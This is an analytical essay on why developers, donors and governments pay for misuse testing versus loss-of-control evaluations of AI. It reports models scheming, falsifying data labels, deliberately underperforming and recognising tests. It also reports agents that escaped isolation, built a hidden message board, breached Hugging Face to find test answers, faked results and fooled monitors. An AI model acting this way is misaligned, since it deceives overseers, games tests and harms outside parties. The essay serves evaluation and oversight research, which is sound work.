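A scenario that strongly nudges a model towards a goal mainly tests whether it can scheme. Apollo Research therefore also runs versions with no nudge, or with no special goal at all, which come closer to testing what the model tends to do. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the version Anthropic released. Without a nudge or a goal, the released model schemed about half as often as the early one. With a strong nudge, the two did not differ significantly. Apollo had recommended against deploying the early version and was later unsure whether that advice had been adequate or too cautious. It has no agreed threshold for how often a model can scheme in artificial scenarios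 before it is too dangerous to release.

Evaluators also read the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do. A wrong data label could be a mistake, but it is much more worrying if the trace contains a plan to falsify the label. The trace can also contain remarks that the situation seems to be a test, which evaluators call verbalised evaluation awareness. Developers often hide these traces from ordinary users, so Apollo needs special access to see them.

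Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes three days of testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, two of them with the model's reasoning visible, in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

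The drop from 36% to 0.17% in Astra's rate of falsifying labels could reflect good behaviour or good detection of tests, because nobody knows how often it suspected a test. Suppose that Astra never falsified labels when it did. If it suspected a test in half of the runs that produced the lower rate, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, which is still tiny. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. If Astra had silently suspected one in 99% of runs, the same overall result would mean that it falsified labels in 17% of the runs it took to be real.

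Other models pose the same problem. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested significantly more. It once greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning. In an earlier test, Apollo Research had found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed and showed strong evaluation awareness. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

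Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight, which is evidence that awareness changes behaviour. By then, the company had made evaluations its second priority, behind research on how scheming might arise during training, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do.

More realistic tests might help. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that hid opportunities to scheme in coding tasks within Google's own alignment research codebases. In a real internal deployment setting, Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed when the prompt encouraged them to be more goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal. The models rarely suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of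 the added prompt rather than the environment. An outside tester would struggle to reproduce this experiment, because the realism came from Google's private code.

### Why Apollo wants to work inside developers

Apollo Research now argues, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that evaluators should be embedded in the developer, with access similar to an employee's. It gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Second, many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which an outside tester can't see through an API. Third, models may recognize that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo adds that the problems behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier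 in development, and that tests of a final model could not have caught them.

What would an embedded evaluator check? Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. A developer should be able to make four claims with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
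- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Conventional outside testing mostly addresses the second claim. To check the first, evaluators need what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment. Apollo's *All Science Papers* describes this as a study of intermediate versions of the model, its behaviour during training, the tasks and reward signals used, and the developer's response to warning signs. Such a study could reveal unwanted behaviour before the model learned to hide it. Unlike an ordinary red-team test, it requires the developer to share some of its most closely guarded information.

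OpenAI agreed to a limited version in November 2026. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, with one area of study for each of the four claims. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months of work, compared with three days of testing for Astra. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Neither company has published a price for the pilot.

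OpenAI still limits this access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the company's agreements with four outside assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar plan to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams.

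Embedded evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to depend on its goodwill. More than 100 researchers and other signatories set out safeguards in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and they oppose embedding organisations that have other significant commercial business with frontier developers. They also want each developer to host several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports would be well suited to tracking research acceleration, since the pace of progress can change between model releases.

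### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It combined evidence on what models can do, what they tend to do and whether anyone would stop them. For the project, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the project.

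The inquiry examined means, motive and opportunity, as a criminal investigation would. To study means, METR gave agents benchmarks and open-ended challenges, including trying to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue deployment would probably need.

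To assess agents' motives, METR mainly examined real incidents, drawn from public documents, private company reports and cheating on METR's own tasks. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It rated how far each agent had knowingly gone beyond its permitted scope and what it had done to avoid detection. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Using real incidents partly avoided the problem of evaluation awareness, but it meant METR could only study behaviour that someone had already noticed.

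An agent's opportunity to behave harmfully depended on monitoring. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though they varied in quality and an agent could disable or fool some of them. METR's *Updates* lists three-week periods that METR staff have spent testing internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI for weaknesses.

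METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But the agents could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It worked on the report in February and March 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its finding about the limits of what agents could hide or sustain may already be out of date.

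METR thinks repeated assessments of whole companies are more promising than tests tied to each public release. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR on three areas: alignment, including whether training may suppress evidence of worse problems; control, meaning whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught; and research acceleration. METR pays for this work mainly from donations and has not published the cost of the Frontier Risk Report.

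## Why a client would pay for one test and not the other

The second premise of the claim, that clients buy misuse testing but not loss-of-control evaluation, rests on an argument about who gains from each. A client pays for a test when its own expected gain exceeds the price. Misuse testing mostly prevents losses to the client, such as a lawsuit or losing a large customer. Loss-of-control evaluation could help prevent a far larger harm, but most of that harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer.

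### Harms and benefits that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost that a company imposes on outsiders a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have injured pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Drivers can punish a carmaker by buying from another one, but pedestrians were never its customers. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders unless courts or regulators make them bear the cost.

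The knowledge a test produces can also be a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and that it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. For example, every developer and government can use Apollo's published finding that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund the next such study. A jailbreak transcript is closer to a private good, because it is mainly useful to the company whose filter failed, and that company can keep it secret until the filter is fixed.

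A client's reason to pay for a test depends on whether the results stay secret as well as on what is tested. If a developer commissions a scheming evaluation and keeps the report secret, the report is a private good. The developer still has only a weak reason to pay for it, because outsiders would bear most of the harm that the report might help prevent.

Private inspection works better when the danger is on the owner's premises. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had a reason to do this even without much concern for the public, because an exploding boiler wrecks its owner's building first.

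### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer is considering two tests:

| | Safeguard test | Loss-of-control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Harm the test might prevent | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Part of the harm the developer bears | $20 million | $500 million |
| Reduction in the chance of the harm | 2 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
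| Expected gain to society | $400,000 | $100 million |
| Expected gain to the developer | $400,000 | $500,000 |

The developer buys the safeguard test because its expected gain from the test is twice the price. It turns down the loss-of-control evaluation because the value to the developer is only half the price, even though the value to society is 100 times the price.

In general, suppose a test costs C and lowers the chance of a harm H by Δp. A developer that bears a share s of the harm breaks even when s × Δp × H = C. In the example, Δp × H is $100 million and C is $1 million, so the developer would buy the test only if it bore at least 1% of the harm, which is $1 billion. It bears 0.5%, so it doesn't buy the test.

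*From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that a frontier AI accident could cost more than the developer could pay its victims. But a very valuable company also has a lot to lose. If a developer worth $200 billion expected the disaster to bankrupt it, reducing the probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $200 million to it, so a $1 million evaluation that achieved this would be well worth buying. If the total harm were $10 trillion, the same reduction would be worth $10 billion to society. The argument therefore implies only that the largest developers will buy too little loss-of-control evaluation, not that they will buy none.

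The result also depends on Δp, which nobody knows. A safeguard tester can count successful attacks before and after a fix, but there is no record of past loss-of-control catastrophes from which to estimate how much an evaluation helps. If the developer in the table believed the evaluation would lower the risk by 0.001 points instead of 0.1, its expected gain would fall from $500,000 to $5,000. Executives who doubt the evaluation's benefit could therefore decline to buy it even if their company stood to lose everything.

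A test can also cost the developer more than its price, because it reduces risk only if the developer acts on the result, and acting can be expensive. Fixing a jailbreak may only require retraining a filter, but responding to evidence of scheming could require postponing a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose the evaluation in the table has a 5% chance of leading to a delay that costs $50 million. That adds $2.5 million to the evaluation's expected cost, and the developer would now have to bear at least 3.5% of the harm for the evaluation to be worth buying.

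These calculations assume that developers care only about profit. Askell and colleagues, who were at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, make the same assumption as a worst case. They find it implausible because the people who run, fund and work for AI companies care about what their products do. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, including those that test for scheming, so at least one developer is willing to pay for some loss-of-control evaluation.

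### Everyday errors and the supply chain

Developers may underinvest in safety even when the harm is modest and falls on their own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice would damage the agencies' reputations, so they either do extra safety training themselves or pay the supplier for a safer model.

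In the model, the cost of such accidents to a firm is b/(k + n^ρ)^β. Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects, n is the amount the supplier collects, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's data carries over to the firm's tasks. The parameter b sets how costly accidents are, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost. The supplier's training helps every firm, but the supplier earns only the fees it can negotiate.

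When the supplier charges a subscription and the firms also do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas put the supplier's investment at φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, where φ is the supplier's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the supplier invests a quarter of that level. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that deal. Meanwhile, competition drives the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

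Tsoy's model concerns safety training, not outside tests, and leaves out catastrophic risks, but it helps explain why companies that deploy AI have become such good customers for safeguard testing. The errors hurt these companies directly, and hurt their competitors too.

### What makes a test easy to sell

Buyers won't pay for a test if they can't act on the result, even when the expected gain is large. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how penetration testers, who attack a company's computer systems at its request, work with the company to fix problems as they find them. Jailbreak testing works the same way, so the client gets fixes for its money. Measuring how often a model schemes in an artificial scenario doesn't give the client a fix. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more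 incidents like the Hugging Face breach as agents become more capable.

This difference is one of degree. After the breach, OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded complex cheating, and began training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. An evaluator with access to the training records might have found the problem earlier, and OpenAI could have fixed it.

Buyers also want a score they can compare with last year's or a competitor's. Irregular's difficulty ratings and Gray Swan's public tracker meet this need for misuse. METR's time horizon used to meet it for autonomy, but METR could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's scheming rates have no agreed danger threshold. A manager would find it hard to justify paying for results they can't interpret.

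Sometimes a developer buys a test because its customers ask for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Underwriters Laboratories, which companies pay to certify their products because people may avoid goods without a trusted mark. A bank that plans to deploy an AI agent will ask about prompt injection, but has much less reason to ask whether the model might one day resist its developer's oversight, because the answer hardly changes what the bank gets for its subscription. Some developers have almost no customers to ask for tests. Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritise releasing its models to outsiders.

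Customers who care about safety may still be unable to judge how safe a model is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. If buyers can't tell a safer model from a riskier one, they won't pay more for the safer one, and the developer has one less reason to commission the test.

Finally, loss-of-control findings can embarrass a developer more than misuse findings. People expect testers to find jailbreaks, and a developer can report that it fixed them before release. A finding that a model deceives its makers is harder to present as good news. Developers can limit this risk through approval rights like those OpenAI had over METR's text. The sample contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also restrict assessors to non-commercial publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.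 OpenAI says it reviews the texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Such terms probably make developers more willing to commission tests that could embarrass them, but they also let developers withhold the findings from others who could use them.

### Severe misuse also harms outsiders

If a terrorist used an AI model to help build a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the developer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore lists severe misuse, along with loss of control, as a catastrophic risk whose full cost AI companies do not bear. If the $100 billion harm in the worked example were a biological attack, every number in that column could stay the same, and the developer would still turn down the evaluation.

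Ordinary cybercrime has the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) argued that because cyberattacks also hurt others, companies may rationally spend less on security than would be best for society. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a government could use to suppress political speech. Safeguards against this might cost the developer more than they brought in, and Microsoft asked for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing such risks.

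Misuse tests can themselves harm outsiders, as one did when Irregular accidentally connected it to the internet. OpenAI (2026) explains that in one exercise, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website's domain, and the model broke into the real site. The price of the test did not account for the harm to the website's owner.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This separates private from public benefit better than the distinction between misuse and loss of control does. A data leak from a customer-service agent is immediate and easy to trace to the product. An attack that combined answers from several models might never be traced to any of them, and a gradual loss of human control over AI research would be diffuse and slow.

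Developers may pay for tests of severe misuse partly because the tests can protect both their own business and the public. A team looking for ways around a model's filters will find weaknesses that petty fraudsters could use as well as ones that matter for biological weapons, so the developer's everyday losses can justify the work. Misuse tests also tend to find problems that developers can fix. If the argument is right, governments will have to pay for tests whose benefit is almost entirely public. The UK's contract with Pattern Labs for tests of whether models raise the risk of catastrophic misuse fits that prediction.

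### What the Hugging Face breach cost OpenAI

Developers also suffer when their own agents misbehave, and the clearest example is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May and June, when agents that were supposed to work in isolation began using a shared software store as a message board and found ways to reach the internet. In July, agents taking a very difficult hacking test rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped it, then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

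Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

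The consequences for OpenAI were serious. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls that would slow its research, and it later deactivated the internal model most responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged significant costs and delays. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation. In late September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company, seeking an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI said the lawsuit had no merit.

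OpenAI has not said how much the incident cost, but even a fairly small loss would justify a test. A $1 million evaluation with a 10% chance of preventing the incident would have been worth buying for any developer that expected to lose more than $10 million from it. A long pause in frontier training almost certainly costs more than that.

An evaluator would also have had problems to find. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed some of the agents' activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how important that activity was. An outside review of which systems OpenAI monitored, and who would respond to a warning,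 might have saved OpenAI many times what it cost.

The breach still imposed costs on outsiders that OpenAI might not have counted. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate an intrusion, and the agents also used accounts on four other services. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service, so they had little reason to demand better containment. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) urged Congress to ensure that the public and downstream organisations do not bear most of the risk from frontier development. Liu reports that Senator Josh Hawley expressed a similar principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", though how far existing law already requires this is unsettled.

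A worse incident could hurt every AI company. *Both eyes open* (2023) describes the possibility that an AI disaster would provoke a government backlash and cause the industry's fortunes to collapse. This gives each developer a reason to want its competitors tested, but little reason to pay for those tests itself. It also weakens the incentive to be careful, since a developer that tests its own agents thoroughly could still suffer from the backlash against a careless competitor.

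### Which loss-of-control questions have a buyer

The easiest tests to sell are those that check whether an agent will damage its users' work. A company that gives an agent access to its files will lose money if the agent deletes the wrong ones, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the permanent deletion of critical files among the harms that auditors should cover. The victim is a paying customer who can easily see the damage and switch to another product, so both the customer and the developer have reasons to pay for a test.

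Agents that overstate their work also cost their users money. If a coding agent falsely reports that its program passed every test, the customer may discover the fault only after releasing the program. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Customers may demand honesty tests less than deletion tests, because they won't complain about deception they never discover. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which would make this problem worse.

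Commercial tests of these failures produce evidence about loss of control, since an agent that ignores its user's limits might also ignore its developer's. But a client will stop paying for tests once its own losses are tolerable. A firm that can accept one deleted folder in 10,000 jobs has no commercial reason to search for a failure that happens once in 10 million jobs and mostly harms other people.

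Tests of a developer's internal agents and monitoring have a narrower market, because the only natural buyers are the few companies that train frontier models. The Hugging Face breach gave those companies a strong reason to buy, but a developer that has gone several years without an incident may start to see the testing as an unnecessary expense.

There are some questions that no ordinary customer would pay to have answered. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether agents inside four competing companies could start a rogue deployment. Each company might pay to learn about its own agents, but none would gain enough from the combined results to pay for assessing the other three. Those results are mainly useful to governments and the public.

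Developers have even less reason to pay for an outside assessment of the pace of AI research. They can already follow their own progress through internal data, and publishing the details could help their competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* observes that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others. A company might therefore welcome a headline about rapid progress, but it has much less to gain from a careful public estimate of how much of that progress came from AI and whether anyone could slow it down.

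The same difficulty applies to better test methods. If someone found a reliable way to stop models from recognising evaluations, every tester and developer could use it, even those that paid nothing towards the research. A company might fund the part of the research that helped with its next release, but it couldn't charge the others for most of what the discovery was worth to them.

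## Where the money for loss-of-control evaluation comes from

METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about half a person-year, although no developer had much commercial reason to buy it. Somebody paid those salaries. The third premise of the claim is that donors and governments pay for loss-of-control evaluation because clients don't, and it is easy to shorten this to the statement that the work is "unfunded". That word can mean several things:

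- Nobody pays, so the work doesn't happen or people do it in their spare time.
- No client orders the work, though someone else may support it.
- A client offers to pay, but the tester turns the money down.
- Someone other than the developer pays.

When a developer doesn't pay for a test, the right response depends on the reason. If nobody pays, a new donor could get the test done. If the tester refuses payment from developers, more demand from them won't change its income. If someone else pays, the test is still funded, and there may be no problem to fix. Many cities, for example, pay for restaurant hygiene inspections out of taxes.

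### METR's donors

METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, which announced in September 2023 that it was spinning the project off. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with RAND, a US research institute, on tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of this was for METR.

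RAND's *Canary* describes the Canary project as helping people anticipate both misuse and autonomy risks, so donors were paying for some misuse testing when commercial firms already sold it. RAND also supports related research from its own discretionary funds.

A year later, METR sought more funding, telling donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main workstreams (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. It also hoped to begin work on alignment safety cases (structured arguments that a model's goals will not lead it to do serious harm) and to track unintended model behaviour over time.

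On 14 August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious Project money. It planned to spend the money on studying autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI was speeding up its own development, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents, among other projects.

Donors have promised METR $71 million but may pay it over several years, so the figure is not METR's annual income. If METR spent $15 million a year, the money would last almost five years. METR will probably spend it faster, because its new plans are broader than its old ones and it competes for staff with AI companies that pay very well.

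The sum is large even by the standards of the commercial testers. Irregular and Gray Swan are the best-known sellers of misuse tests. Irregular had raised $80 million from investors by September 2025, and Gray Swan raised $40 million in a round in May 2026. Judged by the amounts raised, METR, the best-known loss-of-control evaluator, is not obviously poorer than either company. But both companies also have revenue, whereas METR will have to ask its donors for more money.

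METR names many of its supporters, including individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation; and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. The list also includes the UK AI Security Institute, so some of METR's donations come from taxpayers. METR doesn't list amounts, so readers can't tell from the list how concentrated the funding is.

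METR takes no money from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* extends this rule to donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This includes donations from a charitable fund that an employee has already paid into and now advises on where to give. The rule probably costs METR a lot of money, because many AI company employees are newly rich and worried about AI. It does not mention former employees or investors, whose wealth may also depend on an AI company. If METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose the conflict in the affected report.

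Donations through METR's main online channel are unrestricted, so they can fund work that nobody can schedule a year ahead, such as incident investigations. A tester funded entirely by contracts would have to find a buyer after each incident, when the company involved might be least willing to pay.

The money has produced a steady flow of work. METR's index lists eight assessments from March to early November 2026, covering models, risk reports or monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it omits some of METR's other evaluations. Loss-of-control evaluation as a field therefore has funding, though particular tests may still lack a funder.

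### The European Commission as a client

METR also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. METR advises the office on its approach to loss-of-control risks and on technical methods for assessing them.

The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. The Commission also hired Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI developments, to support the same work, and EquiStamp, a US company that stress-tests AI systems. It awarded the contracts in late 2025 for tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models changes over time.

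These contracts probably belong to a larger purchase that the AI Office began preparing in the spring of 2025. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave its value as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. The planned budget for each was:

| Lot | Budget | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | 22% |
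| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The final awards may differ from this plan. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of the formal call in July, put the estimated total at €9.33 million. A change of that size would hardly affect how spending compares across risks. The Commission planned to spend as much on loss of control as on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and only a tenth less than on cyber offence.

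The AI Office has a legal reason to buy evaluations. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice cites three articles of the law. Article 89 lets the office monitor whether developers comply, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or can restrict a model's availability. An official who wanted to restrict a large AI company's model would need evidence strong enough to survive a challenge.

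Contractors provide broadly the same services under each of the five risk lots. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm might happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They build new tests that are private to the Commission, bring existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for reporting results. They also brief officials regularly on new models and incidents. For harder questions, the office can order red teaming or an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it.

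Keeping the new tests private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers, but it also keeps other governments and researchers from using tests that European taxpayers paid for. The Commission is funding the tests so that it can enforce a law, and only some of the knowledge will reach the public.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and red teaming, leads the consortium with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. EquiStamp is one of three subcontractors, so it works for the Commission on misuse as well. The contract runs for three years and includes assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red teaming in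 the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work.

If the loss-of-control contracts also run for three years, €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year. Even if METR received all of it, that would be only about 5% of the $15 million it wanted for 2026, which is consistent with its description of the contract as a small part of its income. The Commission's money might matter much more to a smaller contractor.

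Money for testing severe biological misuse looks rather like money for testing loss of control, which complicates the contrast between the two kinds of testing. Developers buy some biological testing, but governments are important customers, and a nonprofit leads the European consortium that won the CBRN lot. SecureBio (2026) called this work its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The similarity would make sense if most of the possible victims of such misuse have no dealings with the developer.

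Besides the tender, the Commission pays for staff in its AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. At an assumed €100,000 per person, 40 staff cost €4 million a year, compared with about €3 million a year for the three-year tender. The staff cover every risk in the table, and no published figure shows how much of their time goes to loss of control.

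Public employers have trouble hiring for this work too. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, has warned that national authorities in EU member states are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The AI Office recruits from much the same pool.

### The UK's contract and its own staff

The largest UK contract that mentions autonomy is worth £5 million and came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent department of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records that the department signed the contract on 1 July 2025 with Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research organisation. The initial estimate was £2.5 million.

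DSIT chose the contractor from 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. It bought through an existing list of approved AI suppliers, so it didn't have to advertise the contract. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The number of bids suggests that a government with money can find organisations willing to do this work, although many bidders may have been stronger on the cyber half.

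The award notice lists Rethink Priorities UK as the sole contractor and describes the work only as high-quality research and evaluations on AI security risks. It names no individual testers or subcontractors, so it does not show whether Rethink Priorities UK uses its own researchers, hires specialists or passes the work to other organisations. The £5 million should therefore not be credited to any particular loss-of-control evaluator.

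Rethink Priorities had already supplied the department with cyber tests. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), dated September 2024, covers private "capture the flag" evaluations, hacking exercises in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £545,000 contract with Rethink Priorities, running from December 2024 to September 2025, to design and build exercises that isolate the individual skills a cyberattack requires. This work tests misuse capabilities and doesn't show how the later contract divides its effort.

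The notice gives one figure for cyber and autonomy, so the £5 million can't be split between them either. It is more than three times the combined value of the four earlier contracts with Pattern Labs and Faculty for misuse and safeguards work, and more than the planned EU budgets for cyber offence and loss of control put together. If only a quarter went to autonomy, that would still be £1.25 million, a substantial order in a field where a tester may get only three days with a model.

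In October 2024 the department also awarded Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which DSIT (2025) describes as a way to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The fund was for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the notice mentions the institute's research on refusals and jailbreaks. Much of the money probably went on to the people who built the tests, but Smarter Society is the only supplier on record. The notice doesn't mention autonomy or scheming by name, so it is weak evidence of state demand for loss-of-control work.

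Procurement records also omit the cost of the institute's own staff. AISI runs its own evaluations of autonomous capabilities and has a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. AISI's *Expression of Interest* invites security experts and software engineers at every level of seniority to join that team. Staff salaries come from the institute's budget and produce no contract notices, so counting only outside contracts would understate what the UK spends on loss-of-control work, possibly by a lot.

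Like any paying client, the UK and the Commission choose work and pay for it from their own budgets. They are unusual clients because they want to understand models that other organisations build. But if a government counts as a client when it buys misuse testing from Irregular, it also counts when it buys advice on loss of control from METR. The second premise is therefore too broad. It would be more defensible to claim that developers and other private companies don't buy loss-of-control evaluation.

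### OpenAI's offer to pay

OpenAI appears to be a counterexample even to that narrower version. In November 2025 it wrote that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline, depending on their organisational philosophy. Its examples of outside testing for GPT-5 included long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and attempts to subvert oversight, as well as cyberattacks and laboratory planning. The offer therefore covers the main kinds of loss-of-control testing.

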